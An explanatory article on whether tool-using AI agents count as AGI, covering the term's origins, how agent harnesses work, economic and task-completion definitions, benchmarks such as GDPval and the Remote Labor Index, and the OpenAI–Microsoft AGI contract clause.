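# Whether Tool-Using AI Agents Count as AGI, and How Definitions of AGI Shape Timelines

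## What does AGI mean, and how does a tool-using agent work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly the level of a person. The term distinguishes it from programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about a more exact definition. Some ask whether a machine can do people's paid work, others whether it learns new things as quickly as people do, and a machine can pass the first test but fail the second. The science journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

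The disagreement about what AGI means has become more pressing with the spread of tool-using agents. In such an agent, software runs a language model in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a spreadsheet program, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it stops. Some agents now work for hours without help. Whether one of them counts as AGI depends on the definition, and on whether abilities that come from the tools and the surrounding software belong to the agent. Forecasts also depend on the definition, so two people who expect the same machines in the same years will give different dates for AGI if they define it differently.

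### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on the military consequences of new technology by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that the need for people had always limited the scale of arms production and war, because people tire, make mistakes and resist orders. Machines that could replace them would remove that limit. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take a person's place in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

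Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and a second group came up with the phrase independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. He saw two drawbacks in the obvious rival, "strong AI". It implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines really have minds. The new name also echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests.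 The book was published in 2006 as *Artificial General Intelligence* and brought the term into wider use. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after Legg's suggestion.

The term AGI marked a contrast with narrow AI. In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, use "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in a single specialised area, such as medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. They thought most of the field had settled for such programs in the belief that solving many small problems separately would eventually solve the whole problem, and they doubted that it would. On their account, a general system should, like a person, be able to solve problems without being restricted to one domain. It would probably be especially efficient in some domains, and it should combine its general and specialised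 abilities. It should also learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at unfamiliar kinds of problem with experience. A later *Introduction* by Wang and Goertzel also stressed learning, and counted the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas as part of general intelligence.

In these early accounts, Gubrud focused on replacing people at work, whereas Pennachin and Goertzel cared far more about how a system learns. An agent that did every office job but never improved with practice would mostly satisfy Gubrud's account but fail Pennachin and Goertzel's.

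Some researchers disliked the term from the start or reject the idea behind it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, from 2024, collects several of them. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI as the phrase spread, heard it as an insult to colleagues with more limited goals, some of whose work later helped the whole field. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, and are poor long-term planners for related reasons. Pennachin and Goertzel had themselves conceded part of this, writing that human intelligence "is not all that general". If Gopnik is right, a test of AGI has no hidden quantity to detect, and any threshold is a convention that people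 adopt for some purpose. Such a convention can still be useful, but its users have to define it explicitly.

The meaning of AGI has also changed. Musser separates generality from level of ability, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now conflate the two and use "AGI" to mean a machine that surpasses people, which the early researchers would have called superintelligence.

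### The agent loop

Like "AGI", the word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition in the research literature, and the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use. How an agent works is easier to describe.

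*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The software around the model, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts, a description of the folder and permissions available, and finally the user's request. The model receives this prompt as a sequence of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) and generates more tokens in reply.

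If the reply is a message to the user, the loop ends. Otherwise it is a tool call, which is short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command to display a certain file. The harness, not the model, runs the command. It then adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which generates another reply. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

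Each request to the model is independent, so the harness in Codex resends the entire history each time, and a long job's continuity depends on the record the harness keeps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. For *n* steps of *k* tokens, the total is *kn*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the number of steps. Codex avoids most of the repeated computation by adding only to the end of the prompt, so that the server can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged beginning. If the list of tools changes partway through a job, the beginning no longer matches and the server has to start over.

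Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. An agent that makes hundreds of calls can fill the window, and much of the engineering in a modern harness is meant to delay this.

### What a harness may add

The most common remedy is compaction. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter list of items, and the agent continues from there. In an early version, the user had to request compaction, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. The current version runs automatically and includes an encrypted item intended to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation. Anthropic says in its developer documentation that compaction reduces performance only slightly, though it is describing its own feature. It also describes a lighter measure, which is to delete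 old tool results that the agent could fetch again and keep a note that the call took place.

A harness can also let the agent save notes in a file outside the context window and read them back after the window is cleared. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the company's guidance, mentions an agent playing Pokémon that used such notes to keep accurate tallies over thousands of game steps. Codex also retains the reasoning that the model produced before earlier tool calls. The harness passes this reasoning back in encrypted form with the tool results, so the model can build on it when it is next called.

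An agent can also delegate part of a job to a sub-agent, which is another run of a model with an empty context window. The sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only a condensed result. Anthropic's engineers have described a harness for long coding jobs in which one agent plans, a second writes the program and a third evaluates it. They report sessions of several hours and say that harness design substantially affects how well such runs go. InfoQ (2026), covering the same kind of design, notes that humans still calibrate the scoring at the outset. It also expects newer models to take over some of what the harness does now, so the line between model and harness depends partly on when it is drawn.

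An invented example, with made-up figures, shows how the parts work together. An employee asks an agent to total last quarter's travel spending by department and draft an email to the head of finance.

1. The model calls a tool that lists the files in the shared folder. The harness runs it and returns the names, among them an expenses spreadsheet and a file of exchange rates.
2. The model asks for the first rows of the spreadsheet. The columns turn out to be date, employee, department, category, amount and currency.
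3. The model writes a short program to add up the travel rows, and the harness runs it. The output gives $41,200 for Sales, $18,600 for Engineering and $912,400 for Operations.
4. The Operations figure is more than twenty times either of the others. Instead of drafting the email, the model calls for the largest Operations rows. They come from an office in Osaka and add up to 900,000 yen, which the program had counted as dollars.
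5. The model opens the file of exchange rates, finds 150 yen to the dollar, corrects the program and has the harness run it again. The yen rows now come to $6,000 and Operations to $18,400, for a company total of $78,200.
6. The model calls the email tool to save a draft with the table and a line about the conversion. It then writes a closing message to the employee, and the loop ends.

The model wrote the program and picked out the implausible number, while ordinary software did the arithmetic and the harness carried each result forward. Nothing in the loop guaranteed step 4. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call, whether or not the work is right, so if the model had gone straight from step 3 to the email, the run would have ended normally with a total of $972,200.

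### From ReAct to the coding agents

Programs that pursue a goal in steps are much older than language models. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program that Pennachin and Goertzel discuss, broke a goal into ever smaller subgoals until simple rules could handle each one. It solved puzzles but did not learn from them. Today's kind of agent took shape in October 2022 with ReAct, a method from researchers at Princeton and Google in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. In spring 2023 AutoGPT, an open-source program, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop that set its own subtasks. It drew enormous attention, but users soon found that it often got stuck repeating the same steps. Coding agents made the loop dependable enough for daily work. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers were writing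 about coding sessions that ran for hours. Code suits the method because errors show up sooner than in most other kinds of work. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an agent asked to fix a bug runs the existing tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, repairs a formatting error and tests once more.

### What a definition has to settle

One email is not enough to make the expenses agent AGI. To establish what would be enough, a definition has to settle at least eight questions, and even careful proposals leave some of them open. For example, in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" up to "Superhuman". As Scientific American points out, the scale does not specify which tasks to test, how many a system must manage to count as general, or how to measure the human performance it is compared with.

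- Which tasks count? A set of office jobs, a set of exam papers and a set of unfamiliar puzzles can put the same systems in a different order. Exams carry a particular risk, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in the same article: a good score may come from material the model saw in training, and it does not predict what a person with that score could go on to do.
- Which people set the mark? The DeepMind scale's "Emerging" level asks a system only to equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person. A definition could as easily demand the median worker in each occupation, or the best.
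- How often must the system succeed? A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), gives second-hand figures on which the length of job a leading model can do alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The exact numbers deserve caution, but a change in this one setting can clearly move a system a long way.
- How much supervision may it have? The obvious measure, time without human help, can mislead. Huxiu recounts an OpenAI demonstration in which the company's older model spent over 13 minutes building a job-search website for someone changing careers. The newer GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. A stopwatch would favour the older model.
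- At what cost? A system that does an accountant's job for a hundred times an accountant's pay has shown an ability without being of much use to an employer. Lassiter and Bent cite work showing that agents differ widely in how much text they process to reach a result, and that most evaluations ignore this.
- Does physical work count? In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a general machine to "grease a car" as well as read Shakespeare. Robots went on struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions, Mitchell says, shrank to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.
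- May the system use tools? Without them, the model in the expenses example would have had to add up every row unaided. People lean on aids as well: Pennachin and Goertzel observe that for many problems human generality depends on slow methods such as mathematics and programming.
- Does the verdict fall on the model or on the whole system? According to Huxiu, the same model's score on one set of problems varied by 37 percentage points with the interface around it, so a result may belong to the combination more than to the model.

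The definitions in circulation fall into four families, according to what they measure.

- An economic-value definition looks to the paid work a system can do or the money it can make, as OpenAI's Charter does when it speaks of outperforming people at "most economically valuable work".
- A task-completion definition goes by the range, length and difficulty of the tasks a system finishes.
- A cognitive-profile definition requires a system to match people on each of a list of mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention.
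- A skill-acquisition definition requires it to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

Huxiu groups the rival definitions by author instead, and notes that they all come from people who are building the technology. These people know the systems best, but they also have the most to gain or lose from what counts as AGI, so what a definition leaves open deserves as much attention as its wording.

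## What would an agent have to do to meet an economic-value definition?

The best-known economic-value definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would need a way to tell how close a project is, but the Charter does not provide one. Nearly every word of the definition has at least two reasonable readings, and the agents of 2026 count as AGI under some of them but not others.

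### The Charter's wording

The expenses agent described earlier was "highly autonomous" in the sense that it worked alone once it had its instructions. But an employee had already noticed that the head of finance needed the figures, chosen the quarter and put the right files in the folder. An agent can carry out a job without help and still depend on people to find and define the job. The Charter does not specify whether a highly autonomous system must also find and define its own work, or how much correction it can receive along the way.

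"Systems" is broader than "models", so the harness and the tools presumably count. The word is also plural, so a thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, could qualify by together outperforming people at most work, although none of them would be general in the sense early AGI researchers meant.

"Outperform humans" could mean beating the best person at a task, a randomly chosen person or some average, an ambiguity that *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out in company definitions generally. It could also refer to quality, speed or price. Taken literally, "outperform" excludes ties, so a system that did every job exactly as well as a good professional at a tenth of the cost would qualify only if price counts as part of performance.

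"Economically valuable work" usually means paid work, which leaves out raising one's own children. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, though most attempts to measure progress towards its definition do. Measuring work by its value also causes a problem when prices fall. If software takes over translation and the price of translation collapses, translation makes up a smaller share of the value of all work the following year. A system could therefore keep taking over kinds of work and never reach half of the total value. To avoid this, a definition would have to use a list of work and prices from a fixed date.

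### Nilsson's jobs and Suleyman's million dollars

The idea of testing AI by employment is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Under his proposal, which the Foresight Institute quotes at length, an AI program passes if it can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do "acceptably", which is a lower bar than the Charter's "outperform".

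In other respects Nilsson was more demanding. He listed 22 sample job titles from an American job bank, including financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. At least eight are clearly manual, and security guards, tour guides and shop assistants also have to be physically present, so an agent that did every desk job on the list perfectly could do only about half of the jobs. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied that human-level AI must mean being able to do all of those things, because people do them.

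Nilsson also ruled out meeting the standard with a thousand narrow programs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him as arguing for general-purpose, "educable" systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, and adopts this as a practical goal for AGI research. His version therefore requires the ability to learn as well as an economic standard, while the Charter has only the economic standard.

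Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a single task instead. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes it: an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by thinking up a product, writing a business plan for selling it online, finding manufacturers and listing it for sale. Suleyman thought that an AI would do this within two years, that is, by mid-2025. He did not offer it as a test of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, he was trying to measure "artificial capable intelligence", by which he meant the ability to carry out complex tasks independently. (Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has since used a larger sum, a billion-dollar company, as a criterion for AGI itself.)

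Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, while a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could pass if given enough time. At 7% a year, money grows tenfold in 34 years, so the test at least needs a time limit. It also needs repeated trials, because an agent that staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet paying ten times the stake would pass one time in ten with no business sense. The detailed steps about products and manufacturers rule out both shortcuts, but then passing depends mostly on completing those steps and little on making a million dollars.

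Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An agent passes the test for a job if an employer who has seen it do the job, without knowing that it is an AI, would hire it. Once AI can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. Unlike the Charter's definition, Mann's specifies the unit of work, how to weight it and the threshold.

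### What "most" counts

The outcome can depend on those choices. In this invented example, an economy has four workers, who each work 40 hours a week and have five tasks. A new system does some of those tasks better than they do.

| Occupation | Hourly wage | Tasks the system does better | Hours those tasks take | Wages for those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support clerk | $20 | 5 of 5 | 40 of 40 | $800 of $800 |
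| Bookkeeper | $30 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 40 | $900 of $1,200 |
| Nurse | $50 | 2 of 5 | 10 of 40 | $500 of $2,000 |
| Lawyer | $100 | 2 of 5 | 10 of 40 | $1,000 of $4,000 |
| Total | | 13 of 20 (65%) | 90 of 160 (56%) | $3,200 of $8,000 (40%) |

If "most" means most tasks or hours, the system outperforms people at most work and is AGI. If it means most wages, the system falls short at 40%. If it means most whole occupations, the system also falls short, because it outperforms people in only one of four. Mann's measure, which weights whole jobs by money, gives the lowest figure, 10%, because only the clerk's $800 counts.

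The 65% also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If we count the clerk's five tasks for answering customers as one task, and the four bookkeeping tasks that the system can do as another, the same system does 6 of 13 tasks, or 46%, and fails.

Counting whole occupations has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a large change. The bookkeeper still has one task that the system cannot do, so the occupation does not count as automated. But that task takes ten hours a week, so one bookkeeper could now do it for four firms. Unless demand for bookkeeping grew, three in four bookkeepers would lose their jobs. The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers to forecast machines doing every task and the full automation of every occupation as separate milestones.

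### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures part of this. It covers 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and are the occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector among those done mainly on a computer. An occupation counted as mainly computer-based if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital.

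They then recruited professionals, with 14 years of experience on average, to write 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a prospective client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

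To grade the work, experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks. The best system in the first round, in 2025, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a top score of 74% in February 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Developers have released several stronger models since then.

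The Charter requires an agent to "outperform" humans, so ties don't count. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% was made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, so it outperformed professionals on most of the tasks. GPT-5.2, in its highest reasoning setting, won 50% and tied 21%, so it matched or beat professionals on 71% of tasks but outperformed them on only half, which is not quite "most". Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties, since for some tasks there may be little room to improve on the professional's version. That seems fair for measuring ability, though it departs from the Charter's standard. Grading is also partly subjective, since two human experts grading the same comparison agreed 71% of the time.

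Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. The system receives the whole context at the start and gets one attempt, whereas a real employee often has to work out what the task is. When the researchers removed some of the context, performance fell. A high score therefore shows that a system can produce a document once someone has specified it well, which is only the easier part of being "highly autonomous".

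### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, instead uses freelance projects that clients had already paid for, mostly multimedia work such as 3D models, architectural drawings, animation and audio. According to The Decoder, the collection has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 per project. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. The median was 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index.

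In the Remote Labor Index, an agent receives the client's brief and input files from a freelance project. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%.

The rate has risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some news reports give an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads the Scale Labs leaderboard at 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%.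 If all three attempted the full set, those percentages correspond to 51, 50 and 43 projects.

Part of the rise came from a better harness. For the July results, the agents had up to 24 hours per project, a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software, so the original 2.5% probably understated what those models could do.

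Failures can be hard to spot. One project required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D model in the right program to catch this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older AI models. The grader then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Scores from AI graders are therefore doubtful evidence of how much work a system can do, though this grader ranked the AI models in roughly the right order.

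The index also allows a rough estimate of cost, because Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 in computing at the 15.8% success rate, more than the $600 the average client paid. The actual computing cost was lower, because the evaluators set the cap high enough for most projects to finish within it. But this excludes the cost of having a person find the one delivery in six that is acceptable, and a buyer who can't identify it would benefit little from the other savings.

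### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In February 2026, the best AI systems matched professionals about three-quarters of the time on GDPval but only 4% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work, so AGI could seem nearly finished or hardly begun depending on which one a person had read about. Both also use human judges to compare AI products with human ones, so the gap must come mainly from differences in the work being tested.

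The largest difference is probably the medium. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing in ordinary office formats, which language models do best. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects whose results an evaluator could judge by looking or listening, so it is weighted heavily towards images, video, sound and 3D design. Models are generally weaker at this work, and the software is also an obstacle. For example, Photoshop does not run on the Linux machines that the evaluators used, so agents had to use a less capable program.

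The July results count against another explanation that Brand and Burnham mention, the length of the projects, though it seemed reasonable in February. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that had taken people hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

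The number of parts in a project may matter more than the number of hours it takes. A client who orders a 3D model of earbuds and five animations will not accept the package if two of the animations are wrong. If an agent gets each part of a ten-part project right 74% of the time, and the parts are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.74^10, or about 5%. This is only an illustration, because real parts are not independent and a critic agent can catch some of the errors, but it shows how a system can be good at most pieces of a job and still seldom finish the whole job. In the invented economy, likewise, the system did 65% of the tasks but only a quarter of the occupations.

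Neither benchmark represents work as a whole. Brand and Burnham argue that even an agent with perfect scores on both would be far from automating whole professions, because the tasks are self-contained and don't require asking a client what he meant, remembering a company policy or dealing with a colleague. With such an agent, they would expect people to spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

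On this evidence, today's agents meet the Charter's definition only if it is read generously, so that separate tasks count, only office work on a computer is included, and a person can write the brief. They don't meet it if it requires complete freelance projects, since the best agents still fail about four-fifths of these, and they clearly don't meet it if it includes the half of Nilsson's list that needs a body. However, results on both benchmarks are improving quickly, so the conclusion about freelance projects may soon change.

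### Is economic value the right thing to measure?

Some researchers think economic value is the wrong thing to measure, even if it could be measured perfectly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars but is not generally intelligent. Economic value depends on demand, competition and price as well as on what a product can do, so it cannot be a mental ability.

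The iPhone example refutes any definition based on revenue or profit. It is weaker against the Charter's definition, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most kinds of work, and the word "most" requires some breadth, which a profit threshold does not. But a collection of narrow programs could still satisfy the Charter's definition without any general intelligence.

The opposite mismatch seems more serious. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the abilities of one well-educated adult, and separate this "human-level" AI from "economy-level" AI. No single person could outperform professionals at most occupations; a lawyer, for example, would be hopeless as a nurse. If the Charter describes general intelligence, no human has it. Nilsson avoids this problem with the word "educable", since an ordinary person could have learned many of the jobs on his list, but the Charter has no equivalent.

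A definition that requires AI's effects to appear in the economy might also be met a decade after AGI arrives. Patwardhan and colleagues observe that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. Employment and growth figures therefore lag behind what a technology can do, so the team tested ability directly.

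Market figures can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. If AI were simply replacing freelancers, one might expect the hours to shrink.

This objection applies to definitions that depend on market results, and the Charter's wording can be read as a claim about ability alone. But ability is hard to separate from adoption. Companies may not use an agent because their procedures are old-fashioned, or because it fails at things that no benchmark includes, such as knowing when to ask a question. In the second case, slow adoption is evidence about ability. If an agent scores well on a benchmark but companies still aren't using it years later, that is a reason to question the benchmark.

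Defenders of economic definitions can answer that most people care about AGI because of its social consequences. A government planning for unemployment, or a student choosing a profession, needs to know whether machines will do the work, and it matters little to either whether the machines remember things the way people do. Gubrud, too, was concerned with machines replacing soldiers and workers. Suleyman similarly writes that people care about what a machine can do as well as what it can say.

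This seems a good reason to measure economic ability, but a weaker one for calling the result AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI with enormous consequences that could come before or after AGI, including systems able to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid. Neither of these would need to do most people's jobs. The group uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Someone worried about jobs could track that directly without using the term "AGI".

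### The Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the story through OpenAI's public statements, starting with Microsoft's investment in July 2019. OpenAI said then that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived. The only public definition, in OpenAI's Charter, was far too loose to settle a dispute between the two companies.

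In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. According to documents that OpenAI had given to investors, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. That figure came from the limit on those investors' returns, not from any measure of what a machine could do. The iPhone example shows why this kind of definition fails, since one very popular narrow product could in principle earn that much.

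The profit threshold was also imprecise. Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for a system to "generate" a profit, and whether ordinary income from a product would be enough. They also note that such a threshold changes incentives even if the technology stays the same, and may reward delay and vagueness. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft was a disinterested judge, since OpenAI stood to regain control of its technology by reaching AGI early, and Microsoft stood to lose its rights.

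In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed.

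Two months later the companies dropped the arrangement. Under an amendment announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break the existing contract. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through its own cloud. The announcement did not explicitly say that the AGI clause was dead, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that it was, and the terms make this nearly certain.

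OpenAI was also giving the term AGI less prominence elsewhere. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a new statement of principles by chief executive Sam Altman that focuses less on a future AGI than the Charter did and more on present concerns. Under the amended contract, OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

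## Is finishing many long tasks enough?

A task-completion definition judges a system by which tasks it can finish, regardless of what the work is worth. The boldest claim that today's agents already qualify comes from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm. Its January 2026 essay, *2026: This is AGI*, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and announces that it has arrived.

### Figuring things out

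In Sequoia's account, a person who can figure things out has some knowledge, can reason from it, and can keep trying until they find an answer. Language models first gained knowledge through pre-training, in which they learn from vast amounts of text. ChatGPT made the result public in 2022. Reasoning followed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Sequoia dates the third ability, iteration, to the few weeks before its essay, when Claude Code and other coding agents became able to work for hours, fixing their own mistakes and deciding what to do next.

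The main example is a search for a new employee. A founder asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations, the job of representing a software company to outside programmers. The person must be technical enough to earn the respect of senior engineers but also enjoy being on Twitter. The agent first searches LinkedIn for people with that job title at competing companies and finds hundreds. Titles don't show who is good at the work, so it searches YouTube for conference talks, finds more than 50 speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. Half of them have dormant Twitter accounts or only repost their employer's material, but about a dozen have a real following. The agent guesses that people who have started to post less may be losing interest in their jobs, and narrows the list to three on that basis. One has just announced a new job and another runs a company that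 has just raised money. The third is a woman whose employer recently laid off marketing staff and whose last talk was on the subject the founder's startup works on. The agent drafts her an email, completing the whole search in 31 minutes.

This example illustrates iteration well, because nobody told the agent to give up on job titles or to look at conference talks. It is weaker as evidence, because Sequoia names no company and does not report whether the woman replied or was good at the job. People also post less on Twitter for other reasons, such as having a new baby. The agent could have spent the same 31 minutes producing a bad shortlist that looked just as convincing.

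Sequoia concedes that agents still invent facts, lose track of context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, though it considers these failures increasingly fixable. It guesses that agents work reliably for about 30 minutes. It also says it has no authority to propose a technical definition of AGI and calls its own "functional", reflecting the view of investors who care about what a technology does in the world. Sequoia makes its money by funding technology companies, and much of the essay urges founders to build products on agents.

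The larger problem is that the definition does not set a range of tasks, a success rate or a standard of comparison. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a stricter definition in 2022. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he required reliability at least comparable to a person's, and wanted a single system to pass three or more of five set tasks, one of which was making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. An agent that can figure things out, but less reliably than a person, would meet Sequoia's definition but not Marcus's.

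### Performance and generality

The scale that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023 fills in some of these blanks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd traces their approach to a 2007 paper in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues, introduced the scale and splits this ability into performance, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

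The levels above "Emerging" compare systems with skilled adults. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" general system reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) also rates narrow systems. It lists the Go program AlphaGo as a Virtuoso and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman. No general system in that version had reached even the Expert level.

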